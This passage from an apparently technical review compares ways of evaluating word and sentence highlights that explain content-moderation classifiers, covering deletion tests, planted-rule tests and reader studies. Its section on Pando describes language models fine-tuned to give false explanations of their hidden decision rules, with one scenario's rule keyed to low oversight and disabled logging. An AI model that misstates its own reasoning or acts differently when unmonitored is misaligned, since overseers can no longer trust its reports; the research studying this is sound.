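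They measured how far deletions move a text from normal ones. They computed BERT's summary embedding, a single vector that many classifiers use as their input, for each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Then they deleted either a random sentence or the same number of words at random, and compared the new embeddings with the originals. The Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, was 8.6 after deleting words and 4.1 after deleting a sentence.

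In a second experiment, they trained another model to tell the embeddings of altered texts from those of unaltered ones. This time they removed either five words or one sentence, and tested four language models on text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, the *New York Times* and Reddit. Sentence deletions were harder to detect in every case, even though the average sentence in the Wikipedia passages has about 27 words, more than five times as many as the shorter deletions removed. For three of the language models, the detector did little better than guessing when a sentence was removed, but with RoBERTa it could still often recognise the deletion.

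This favours testing whole sentences, although the embeddings came from general language models, not moderation classifiers. Removing one sentence may also be less noticeable in a five-sentence passage than in a two-sentence comment. Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be the better unit for tweets, and paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend heavily on each other.

They then built an explainer called GUTEK, which deletes a few sentences at a time and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. They compared it with LIME, which does the same with words, by adding up LIME's word scores within each sentence. The test used classifiers that decide whether a passage can answer a question, and counted the sentence containing the answer as the correct highlight. With ten altered texts for each passage, GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 for overlap with that sentence and LIME scored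 37.7. With a hundred altered texts, LIME reached only 58.0. Both methods rely on deletion, so the experiment doesn't show how well gradients would do. It also assumes that the classifier uses the answer sentence.

A shortened comment can read naturally and still mislead, because deleting a sentence can change what the others mean. Consider "A man shouted this at my son on the bus. 'I'll cut your throat.' We've told the police." Without its first sentence, the comment reads more like a threat, and the score might rise from 0.40 to 0.80, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.40. The classifier would have used the first sentence as evidence against a threat, but the 0.80 would not measure the evidence for a threat in the original comment.

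### Comparing highlights that remove different amounts of text

Deleting a thirty-word sentence will usually change the score more than deleting a five-word one, even if neither has much to do with the flag. Summed gradient norms favor long sentences, so a highlighter that uses them will do better on a deletion test than it should.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a similar bias in a newer kind of test, which uses the scores as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the sufficiency version and an 80% chance of being removed in the comprehensiveness version. Removing a word means replacing its embedding with a vector of zeros. Both versions divide the resulting change in the model's output by the change from blanking out the entire text.

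A method can exploit both versions by giving every word a high score, even though this doesn't single out any words. If every score is 1, the sufficiency test leaves the text unchanged and the comprehensiveness test erases all of it. The method then gets a perfect 1 on the first test and a 1 on the second.

To prevent this, Huang and Chan fix the share of words $\pi$ that each method may keep on average. They raise all $m$ scores in a text to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that

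$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a second method gives them the squares of those scores: 0.81, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 60% of them on average and the second keeps 43.5%. With $\pi$ set to 0.435, the correction squares the first method's scores and leaves the second's unchanged, so both methods get the same result.

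Huang and Chan tested the correction on words, with the language models Llama and Mistral. Their own gradient-based method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the texts more natural, because zeros still replace whole words. For sentence highlights, a simpler control would be to delete a random stretch of the same length from elsewhere in the comment and compare the drop with the one from deleting the highlighted sentences.

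### How gradients did in word-deletion tests

DeYoung and colleagues compared simple gradients with LIME and with random scores. These four datasets all used a BERT-based model:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: gradient | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
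| Reading comprehension | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness in all seven ERASER datasets, so they carry information about how removing words affects the prediction. LIME beat gradients in six of the seven, but it has an advantage because it learns its scores from texts with missing words, and the test also removes words. On sufficiency, gradients were slightly worse than random scores in three datasets, including the fact-checking one.

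A year later, Atanasova and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict. They compared gradient methods with LIME, occlusion and a sampling version of SHAP on three tasks and three kinds of network, and concluded that gradients were best overall. That verdict combines five properties, one of which is agreement with words that people had marked, so it is partly about plausibility. Their test of faithfulness masked the highest-scoring words in steps of 10% and tracked how the classifier's performance fell. In the results for BERT, a lower number means that the scores were better at finding the words the classifier needed:

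| Word scores | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient × input | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |

On short texts such as tweets, the gradient norm did much better than chance. On film reviews, the only texts with many sentences, it did no better than chance, and its results varied widely between five training runs of the same model. Moderators' comments are often closer in length to tweets, which is encouraging, but these results are for scores given to words rather than sentences.

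Signed gradient × input did about as badly as random scores on the short texts and worse than random on the reviews. For the signed version, Atanasova and colleagues average the products across embedding dimensions, which ranks words in the same order as the sum that defines gradient × input. The unsigned version takes the L2 norm of the products instead, so positive and negative products can't cancel. The signed version's poor results are awkward for sentence highlighting, which needs signed scores to add them up in logit points.

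Occlusion's poor result seems surprising because the test also works by deletion. One likely reason is that occlusion deletes one word at a time, while the test masks at least a tenth of the words together. In a long review full of praise, removing any single word makes little difference to the prediction, so occlusion's ranking of the words may be mostly noise.

DeYoung and colleagues and Atanasova and colleagues ranked LIME and gradients in opposite orders on film reviews, but they used different tests. DeYoung and colleagues removed up to half the words and measured the resulting drop in probability, while Atanasova and colleagues masked up to all the words and measured how well the classifier performed across the dataset. The models also differed slightly. A claim that gradients are "faithful" should therefore specify which test was used.

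### Metrics that pick different winners

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, found this kind of conflict in hate-speech detection, using about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab and 7,000 Portuguese comments from Instagram. They based their explanations on attention, the weights a transformer uses to mix information between words, and left gradients to future work. Gradients may behave differently, since in all seven ERASER datasets, removing the words with the most attention lowered the score less than removing those with the largest gradients.

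Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of using words people had marked to train a classifier. In MRP, the model first learns to predict hidden marks and then to classify posts. SRA trains the model to classify while pushing its attention towards the marked words. They tested both with a hard metric, which removes or keeps whole words, and a soft one, which shrinks each word's embedding according to its score.

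For the standard versions on the English posts, SRA did better on hard sufficiency (−0.013, against 0.067 for MRP), while MRP did better on soft sufficiency (0.145, against 0.283 for SRA). Overall, SRA did better on the hard tests of faithfulness, except for comprehensiveness in English, and MRP did better on the soft ones.

Across model versions, the correlation between hard and soft sufficiency was −0.46 in English and −0.21 in Portuguese. For comprehensiveness it was 0.41 and 0.01. With only about ten models per language, none of these figures is clearly different from zero, so they don't establish that the metrics oppose each other. Still, two measures of the same property should agree much better than this. SRA concentrates its attention on fewer words, so the soft metric may leave less of the text in place, which would be the bias that Huang and Chan describe. The study can't confirm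 this because it doesn't control for the amount of text retained.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by contrast, were negatively correlated within each kind of metric, from −0.52 to −0.90. Muscato and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the conflict is between the hard and soft versions of the metrics. By their definitions, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so a negative correlation means that models which did well on one tended to do well on the other.

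They also asked five people to rate the faithfulness of 40 explanations by judging whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words, but such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Can a gradient predict a real edit?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., August 2026) raises a more basic objection to gradients. People want to know what happens if a sentence is removed or rewritten, but gradients measure local sensitivity, which answers that question only if the model is roughly linear over the whole edit. Ordinary training does not ensure this, and the user may have no way to tell whether it holds.

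They propose two conditions for a faithful explanation. Under agreement, the explanation must predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in the logit, $\Delta$ the actual change and $\xi$ the error that the user will tolerate, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

Validity requires training that prepares the model for the edited text, such as training on texts with masked words. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fail agreement and that occlusion fails validity. They work at Guide Labs, which designed and trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet such conditions, so they have an interest in the older methods failing. Their case against gradients rests on definitions and earlier research, and it can be checked with arithmetic and experiments.

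The invented classifiers from earlier give a first test. Here gradient × input predicts how far the logit will fall when one or both of the two main sentences disappear:

| Comment | One deleted: predicted | Actual | Both deleted: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord (call to arson; then also the insult) | 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Petrol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two threats, capped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
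| Two threats, smooth curve | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 5.99 |

With a tolerance of half a point, the gradient passes whenever one sentence is deleted but fails in three of the four cases where two are deleted. Both results are possible because agreement is defined relative to a chosen set of edits. The claim that gradients fail agreement is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the edits.

Experiments with trained models support part of the objection. Gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness in all seven ERASER datasets and found the important words in tweets much better than chance, so they must contain some information about large edits. But those tests measure whether the ranking is useful, and agreement also requires predicting the size of the change. The gradient norm can't do this because it doesn't predict the effect of any particular edit. Signed gradient × input does predict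 an effect, but it ranked words no better than chance in BERT. The objection is strong against reading a gradient score as "deleting this sentence would lower the logit by 2", and weaker against using gradients to decide which sentences to test first.

The claim that users can't tell how linear a model is seems too pessimistic for short comments. A developer can replace every token of a sentence $s$ with a mask token whose embedding is $e'$, and compare the actual fall in the logit with the gradient's prediction:

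$$\hat\Delta_s = \sum_{i \in s} (e_i - e')\cdot g_i$$

Testing each sentence in a five-sentence comment takes five extra forward passes. The prediction and the test should use the same edit. Plain gradient × input predicts the effect of setting embeddings to zero, which is a different edit from deleting the sentence. Anyone who has run all five tests already knows the effects and doesn't need the gradient for that comment. The comparison is therefore most useful on a sample, to find out whether gradients are accurate enough to use on comments that nobody will test.

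The validity objection to occlusion is also weaker for sentences than for words, because a three-sentence comment with one sentence removed is usually just a two-sentence comment, and the training data contains plenty of those. Almost no ordinary classifier meets the condition if it is read strictly, since ordinary classifiers aren't trained on comments with missing sentences. But Rychener and colleagues' measurements suggest that texts with a sentence removed are fairly normal inputs for most language models, though less so for RoBERTa.

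A developer who wants a stronger guarantee could mask random sentences during training, as Madsen and colleagues recommend for input attributions in general. But in moderation, if the mask covers the only threat in a comment and the label is still "violence", training rewards the classifier for flagging the harmless sentences that remain. Reviewers would have to relabel the masked comments.

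## Do gradients find the right passage when the classifier's rule is known?

Deletion tests depend on how a classifier reacts to shortened text, and agreement with people measures how plausible a highlight is, so neither shows for certain which sentence an ordinary classifier relies on. Researchers can instead train a classifier to follow a rule they choose, such as "flag every comment that contains the word *zorp*". If the classifier follows the rule on new comments, a faithful highlight must include *zorp*, which is easy to check.

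*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example of how human judgement can mislead. In a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname Kolstad appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a topic classifier probably learns the name as a sign of electronics. One explanation method marked the name in a post, but the human annotator didn't. Scoring the method by its agreement with the annotator would have penalised it for being right. Sarpong and Commey make the same point in favour of planted rules, which, unlike human marks, show what the model relies on.

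To test explanation methods, Poerner and colleagues join fragments of posts on different topics and give a method a point if its top word falls in a fragment whose topic matches the classifier's prediction. The classifier assigned one joined post to Middle East politics, but the gradient norm ranked "denominational" first, a word from a fragment on another topic. They recommend LIMSSE (their variant of LIME), layer-wise relevance propagation and a similar method called DeepLIFT. But they assume that the classifier found its evidence in the matching fragment, which they expect to be true only on average. Planting a known rule removes most of that doubt.

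### Planting words in a toxicity classifier

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out an early protocol for this. They used short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. To each dataset they added copies of existing texts with invented words inserted at random positions, which made the dataset 20% larger. The inserted words alone set the labels of these copies, under one of three rules:

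- **One word:** "#1" makes the text toxic and "#0" makes it harmless.
- **Word in context:** "#0" and "#1" count only if a further special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and whichever comes first sets the label.

For the two-word rules, they also added one of the words to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that an odd word alone wouldn't reveal the rule.

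They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a planted rule, every BERT model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

Each method's score is the share of planted words among its top-ranked words, counting only as many top words as the rule uses (one or two). These are the results for the Wikipedia comments. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence.

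| Word scores | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
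| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was almost perfect. Its worst result on any dataset was 0.87, for the word in context in full film reviews. Gradient × input found fewer than half of the planted words in the same comments. For the word in context, a reader would have to go 88 words down its ranking, on average, to find both words, compared with two for the gradient norm. With the LSTM, gradient × input did better than the gradient norm, so a developer can't assume that a formula that worked on one network will work on another.

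Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have shortcut connections. They don't explain why gradient × input failed, but BERT's design suggests a reason. BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before its first layer, so doubling an embedding changes little or nothing after that. Gradient × input measures the effect of such scaling, so it would be left with mostly noise. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline follows a path along which only the size of the embeddings changes, so this would also explain why it scored the same as gradient × input on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, with either the logit or the probability as the target.

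Smaller choices also affected precision. Averaging the numbers in a token's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, lets positive and negative values cancel, and BERT's precision on the comments fell to between 0.41 and 0.46. With integrated gradients and a mask baseline, switching the target from the logit to the probability lowered precision on the one-word rule from 0.69 to 0.27, which supports using the logit with this method.

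The gradient norm's near-perfect scores contrast with Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test, in which it did no better than chance on film reviews. But the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, because a planted word settles the label by itself, while an ordinary review spreads its opinion over dozens of words. Bastings and colleagues also report only one training run, so the small differences in their results may not mean much. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also modified datasets to create known answers. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps and recommend testing new methods this way before deployment.

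None of the three rules covers duplicated evidence, as in the comment with two threats. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) includes rules that either of two triggers can satisfy. Its models answer a fixed question with a probability in one forward pass, and its explanation methods use deletion instead of gradients. SHAP recovered the relationship between the two triggers in 89.3% to 100% of cases when it worked with logits, but in only 57.1% to 82.1% with probabilities. The gradient norm's success with a single planted word may not extend to rules like these.

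### Hidden rules over ten fields

In a larger test, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input describes ten labelled fields, and the rule uses one to four of them.

The three scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and judging a policy violation. A policy text describes the circumstances of a request to an AI system in short statements such as "Oversight is High. Logging is On." Under a rule, the answer might be yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each rule is a decision tree, a series of tests on single fields that leads to an answer, and its depth is the number of fields it uses. The researchers trained 20 models for every combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, and kept only those that followed their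 rule at least 95% of the time.

Some models were trained to explain their real rule, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain themselves. The training varied because an investigator might learn the rule simply by asking the model. A moderation classifier that only outputs a score is most like the models not trained to explain themselves, so the main figures below come from those 240 models.

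The investigator was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random texts with the model's answers and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other texts. One version of the investigator had only the texts and answers, and each of the others also had the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten texts. The gradient tool computed gradients of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit and scored each field by summing the gradient norms of its tokens.

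### Relevance patching

Another version of the agent used relevance patching. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) designed this method in *RelP* to estimate the effect of replacing one internal component's output with its output for a different text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a replacement model with the same forward pass, so the model computes its answer as usual, and a modified backward pass, which changes how scores travel back through the network.

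In the backward pass, the method treats some quantities as constants even though they depend on the text. These include the attention weights, the number by which a normalisation layer divides its inputs, and part of each activation function. A common activation function, GELU, turns a number $x$ into $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with $x$. Its ordinary slope is

$$\Phi(x) + x\,\Phi'(x)$$

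At $x = -0.75$, $\Phi(x)$ is about 0.23 and the second term is about −0.23, so the slope is about 0. An ordinary gradient passes almost nothing back through this point, even though later layers use the function's output of −0.17. Relevance patching holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed, which removes the second term and leaves a slope of about 0.23.

Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from ordinary gradients and from relevance patching with the measured effects of replacing components. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for relevance patching. This was an extreme case, and the test concerned components inside the network, not input words. Relevance patching also wouldn't help with the comment with two threats, where the flat stretch came from a ReLU whose output was 0. Holding that ReLU's factor of 0 constant still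 passes nothing back.

### Better at naming fields than at predicting decisions

Zhong and colleagues measured how often the agent predicted the right answer for the other texts. They also compared the fields named in the agent's rule with those in the real rule, using an F1 score, which penalizes both missed fields and wrongly named ones.

| Fields in the rule | Answers predicted: no tool | Gradient | Relevance patching | Field F1: no tool | Gradient | Relevance patching |
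|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 92.5 | 97.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 75.5 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 68.5% | 70.9% | 44.5 | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 58.6% | 60.8% | 34.0 | 48.3 | 56.7 |
| Average | 75.0% | 77.9% | 79.7% | 61.6 | 73.6 | 78.4 |

On average, gradients raised the share of correct predictions by 2.9 percentage points and the field score by 12 points. The 90% confidence intervals overlap for the predictions but not for the field scores. In the policy scenario, the share of correct predictions rose from 76.8% to 80.5% with gradients and to 81.4% with relevance patching.

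The gap between the two measures makes sense because knowing which fields matter is only part of knowing the rule. A tree over four fields contains 15 separate tests, each with its own cut-off or value, and ten examples can't determine them all. In one case from the car scenario, the rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and relevance patching ranked those three highest on average. GPT-5.1 still left horsepower out of its rule, and the agent predicted only 75% of the answers correctly.

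The gain in prediction is also modest compared with what a good guess about the form of the rule achieves. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a vote among them. It predicted 77.1% of answers without access to the model's internals, almost as many as the agent with gradients, but its field score was 68.0, well below the 73.6 achieved with gradients.

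The field score is therefore more relevant to someone debugging a classifier. It is useful for a developer to learn that a classifier reacts to "immigrants", even without knowing exactly when the word changes the decision. Prediction is closer to what Madsen and colleagues want from an explanation, which is to show what a real edit would do. Gradients helped a little with prediction here, but only after a language model had turned them into a rule.

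The other tools for looking inside the models didn't reliably beat the agent without a tool. But when a model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, reading its explanation worked better than any tool. The agent answered 81.8% of questions correctly with the explanation and 75.8% with gradients. When the explanations were false, reading them lowered the agent's accuracy to 73.1%, compared with 77.6% with gradients.

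### What the field scores respond to

To find out why gradients helped, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores directly, without GPT-5.1. They used 80 models from the car scenario and the five fields with two possible values, such as colour (black or white). They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, which value the field had, and whether the field was in the model's rule. For comparison, the table includes the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate layers into words.

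| Scores | Explained by which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the field is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, summed | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being read, whether or not the model used that field. Of the three factors in the analysis, the rule had the largest effect on summed gradient norms, but together the factors leave about 74% of the variation in those norms unexplained, compared with 39% for relevance patching.

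The researchers also checked each of the ten fields separately. For "price", for example, this meant comparing a random score from a model that uses the price with one from a model that ignores it. Averaged over the fields, the model that uses the field had the higher gradient score 85% of the time, and the figure was at least 79% for every field. With relevance patching, the average was 90%.

This comparison keeps the field the same and changes the model, which is easier than a highlighter's task of ranking different passages in one text for one classifier. Summed norms could get that ranking wrong, since price averaged 45.6 in models that ignored it, while colour averaged only 25.8 in models that used it. A price such as $50,000 probably has more tokens than "black", which would increase its sum. Relevance patching did better, because its lowest average for a field in the rule (7.7, for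 seat capacity) was above its highest for a field outside the rule (7.3, for price).

### One text or ten

The agent saw scores for ten texts and an average across them, whereas a moderator sees the highlight for one comment. Scores for a single text can miss the field that the rule depends on, as an example in *Pando* using relevance patching shows. The rule depended only on fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg), and the model answered yes for cars with low mpg. For a car with 35 mpg, where the answer was no, fuel economy scored 43.1 and the next field 17.0. For a car with 30 mpg, where the answer was yes, fuel economy scored only 2.5, behind price, horsepower and year. For another "yes" with 25 mpg, it wasn't among the top four fields.

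Fuel economy had the highest average over the ten texts, at 20.7 against 9.8 for horsepower. The agent settled on a cut-off of 32 mpg, which predicted 97% of the other answers correctly. But someone asking why the model said yes to the car with 30 mpg would have seen its price highlighted. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise high fuel economy and to say yes whenever it didn't find any. One example can't show how common this is, but it does show that a good average across texts can hide wrong highlights on individual decisions. In moderation, those could be the flags that people appeal.

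A field can also be part of the rule without deciding a particular case. As with the two threats, changing one field may leave a flag in place because another field is enough alone. Zhong and colleagues count a field as relevant if changing it alters the answer in more than 1% of trials. That criterion is right for recovering the rule, but a person contesting one flag needs to know what mattered in that text.

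### From fields to sentences

The policy scenario is close to a test of sentence highlighting, although it is described as a test of "fields". Each field in its evaluation texts has its own short sentence, so adding up a field's token scores is nearly the same as scoring a sentence. The agent's predictions improved about as much in this scenario as in the others. But the detailed analysis of scores used the car texts, which put all ten fields in one sentence.

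Users' posts are much less uniform than the texts in the experiment, which all contain the same ten pieces of information with known boundaries. Those pieces differ in length by a few tokens, while sentences in a post can differ by thirty words, so the bias of summed norms is more serious in posts. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings the relevant features may be spread out or expressed only indirectly.

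Knowing a classifier's rule doesn't always identify a single correct sentence. A classifier that has learned to flag threats against identifiable people would have to use all three sentences of the comment "Dan lives at number 40. Bring the bats. He won't be laughing tomorrow." The first sentence names the target, the other two make the threat, and "he" refers to Dan only because of the first. Experimenters could avoid this problem by planting an invented word, but the test would then be as easy as Bastings and colleagues' one-word rule. Planting passages that share a meaning, such as threats to damage property, would be more realistic. However, the classifier might learn to rely on words like "burn" and "smash" instead, and the experimenters would no longer be sure of the right answer.

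A test between these extremes seems feasible. Researchers could write a few hundred harmless sentences of varied length, train a classifier to flag comments that contain certain pairs of them, and insert those pairs into real comments. Some comments could include two complete pairs, to test cases where the evidence is duplicated. Scoring the highlight on each flagged comment separately, instead of averaging, would show how often a moderator would look at the wrong sentence.

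## Are highlighted sentences more stable and more useful to readers than highlighted words?

Highlighting whole sentences gives the reader context but no longer shows which word raised the score. Rychener and colleagues use the example of a film review in which the important word is "worst". The full sentence shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay or storyline. But they also think word highlights are easier to understand at a glance.

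Zafar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of highlighted sentences and highlighted words. They trained four models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) on IMDB film reviews, medical abstracts, and Wikipedia articles with either a promotional or a neutral tone, which gave twelve combinations of model and dataset. The reviews averaged 10 sentences, the abstracts 8 and the articles 117.

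### Two tests with random weights

For the first test, they trained each model twice, changing only the random numbers it started from. The two versions gave the same label to at least 96% of the reviews and articles, and to 80% to 91% of the abstracts. They reasoned that if two classifiers behave almost identically, their highlights should match.

The second test compares a trained model with a copy whose final layers have random weights. Here the highlights should differ, because the copy hasn't learned the task.

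Both tests list the highest-scoring quarter of the words or sentences for each model. The overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has two sentences and they share one, the overlap is 1/3.

Sentences did better than words on both tests in the main results, which are for BERT on film reviews with scores from SHAP, an occlusion-based method. The two trained models had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of the reviews, but never the same top quarter of words. The trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common in 49% of the reviews, and no top words in common in 8%.

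They did not do better on both tests with integrated gradients. The table counts the combinations, out of twelve, in which sentences beat words.

| Sentence scores | Two trained models: sentences overlapped more | Trained and untrained: sentences overlapped less |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, dropping whole sentences | 8 | 10 |
| SHAP, summing token scores | 8 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, summing token scores | 7, with one tie | 2 |

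With integrated gradients, sentence highlights usually matched better than word highlights between two trained models, but they also matched better between a trained model and one that hadn't learned the task. The second result makes the first much less impressive, because a tool that ignored the model and always highlighted the longest sentence would match perfectly in both comparisons.

Sentence length may be part of the problem, since a sum can grow with the number of tokens. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SHAP scores summed in the same way passed the second test in ten cases.

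Zafar and colleagues also left the encoder, the part of the model that converts tokens into context-dependent embeddings, unchanged in the untrained copies and randomised only the layers after it. One copy happened to give the same label as its trained counterpart to 97% of the Wikipedia articles, so some overlap between their highlights would be reasonable.

The first test also has a weakness, because two classifiers can make the same decisions for different reasons. In the comment with two threats, one classifier might rely on the first threat and the other on the second. Faithful highlights would then differ, and the test would treat the difference as a fault.

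### Why fewer pieces match more often

Few sentences also make a perfect match likelier. The table shows what would happen if both models chose their top quarter at random.

| Text | Pieces chosen | Identical choices | No overlap | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences | 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 8 sentences | 2 | 3.6% | 54% | 0.18 |
| 200 words | 50 | practically never | practically never | 0.14 |

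The average overlap doesn't differ enormously, but the extreme results do. There are only 28 ways to choose two sentences out of eight, but about $10^{47}$ ways to choose 50 words out of 200.

The two models had the same top sentences in 53% of reviews, which is far above chance for a text of typical length. They never had the same top words, but this doesn't show that word scores are much less stable, because 50 words are much harder to match exactly than two sentences. If each highlighted item had an 80% chance of appearing on the other model's list, independently of the rest, both sentences would match in 64% of texts, while all 50 words would match in about one text in 70,000.

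The result for no overlap has the same problem. Random choices from eight sentences have nothing in common 54% of the time, so the 49% that Zafar and colleagues found is about what two unrelated rankings would give. That is a good result for the second test, but word rankings could hardly have reached 49% even if they were completely unrelated.

On the Wikipedia articles, which have far more sentences, the advantage on the first test disappeared. When SHAP dropped whole sentences, the two trained models agreed less on sentences than on words for all four kinds of model, by 4 to 25 percentage points. With integrated gradients, sentences did worse than words for three kinds of model and tied for the fourth. Moderators' comments usually have few sentences. If a comment has three sentences and the tool highlights one, two random choices match a third of the time, so reports of stability on comments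 should include the agreement expected by chance.

### Stability in other senses

SHAP's results can also vary between runs on the same text, because it usually samples combinations of words or sentences at random. Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on the same texts and models. For film reviews, the overlap between runs was 62 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for words. They allowed more than 2,000 samples per text, and ten sentences have only 1,024 combinations, so SHAP could cover nearly every combination. When they instead ran SHAP on tokens and summed the scores within each sentence, sentences were less stable than words in eight of the twelve comparisons.

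The benefit therefore came from dropping whole sentences rather than from displaying them. It doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which uses no random sampling and gives the same map each time for a fixed model, text and baseline.

None of this tests what happens when a user edits the text. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) found that small edits to the input changed the most influential word more often in BERT and RoBERTa than in models that generate text, with the largest gap on film reviews. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared attention-based word rankings across ten variants of a model and found an average rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Its author calls this result preliminary, and it concerns attention rather than gradients. Both results suggest that word highlights can be unstable, but neither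 shows that sentence highlights would be more stable.

Zafar and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pieces of each text until the classifier changed its label. For BERT on film reviews, they had to remove 15% of the text using SHAP's word scores and 61% using its sentence scores. With integrated gradients, the figures were 39% and 78%. Higher figures for sentences are unsurprising because deleting a sentence also removes its neutral words, and reviewers tend to repeat their opinion. A bigger concern for gradient highlights is that integrated gradients needed more deletion than SHAP in all twelve combinations when SHAP scored whole sentences directly, although SHAP, like LIME, has an advantage on deletion tests.

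### Do sentence highlights help people label texts?

Zafar and colleagues recruited participants for their reader study through Toloka, a crowdsourcing site. Each participant labelled either 50 film reviews as positive or negative, or 50 Wikipedia extracts as promotional or neutral. Some saw plain text, some saw highlighted words and some saw highlighted sentences. The highlights covered at most a tenth of each text, so the researchers highlighted only part of any sentence that exceeded this limit.

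| | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: time for 50 | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: time for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.87 | 35 min | 0.62 | 38 min |
| Words | 0.80 | 35 min | 0.61 | 52 min |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 35 min | 0.65 | 34 min |

On the film reviews, people did best without any highlights. Sentences did less harm than words, but the difference between them had a p-value of 0.03, and the researchers had set a limit of 0.017 to allow for several comparisons. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the highlights had no effect.)

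On the Wikipedia extracts, the group shown sentence highlights had the highest accuracy, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant ($p = 0.19$), and neither was the difference between words and sentences ($p = 0.10$). The paper's summary nevertheless calls sentence highlights "significantly more effective" than word highlights.

The evidence is probably even weaker than these p-values suggest. The tests treat every answer as independent, although each person gave 50. The number of answers also implies only 12 to 15 people in each group, so one careless participant could noticeably change a group's accuracy. The times also varied widely between people.

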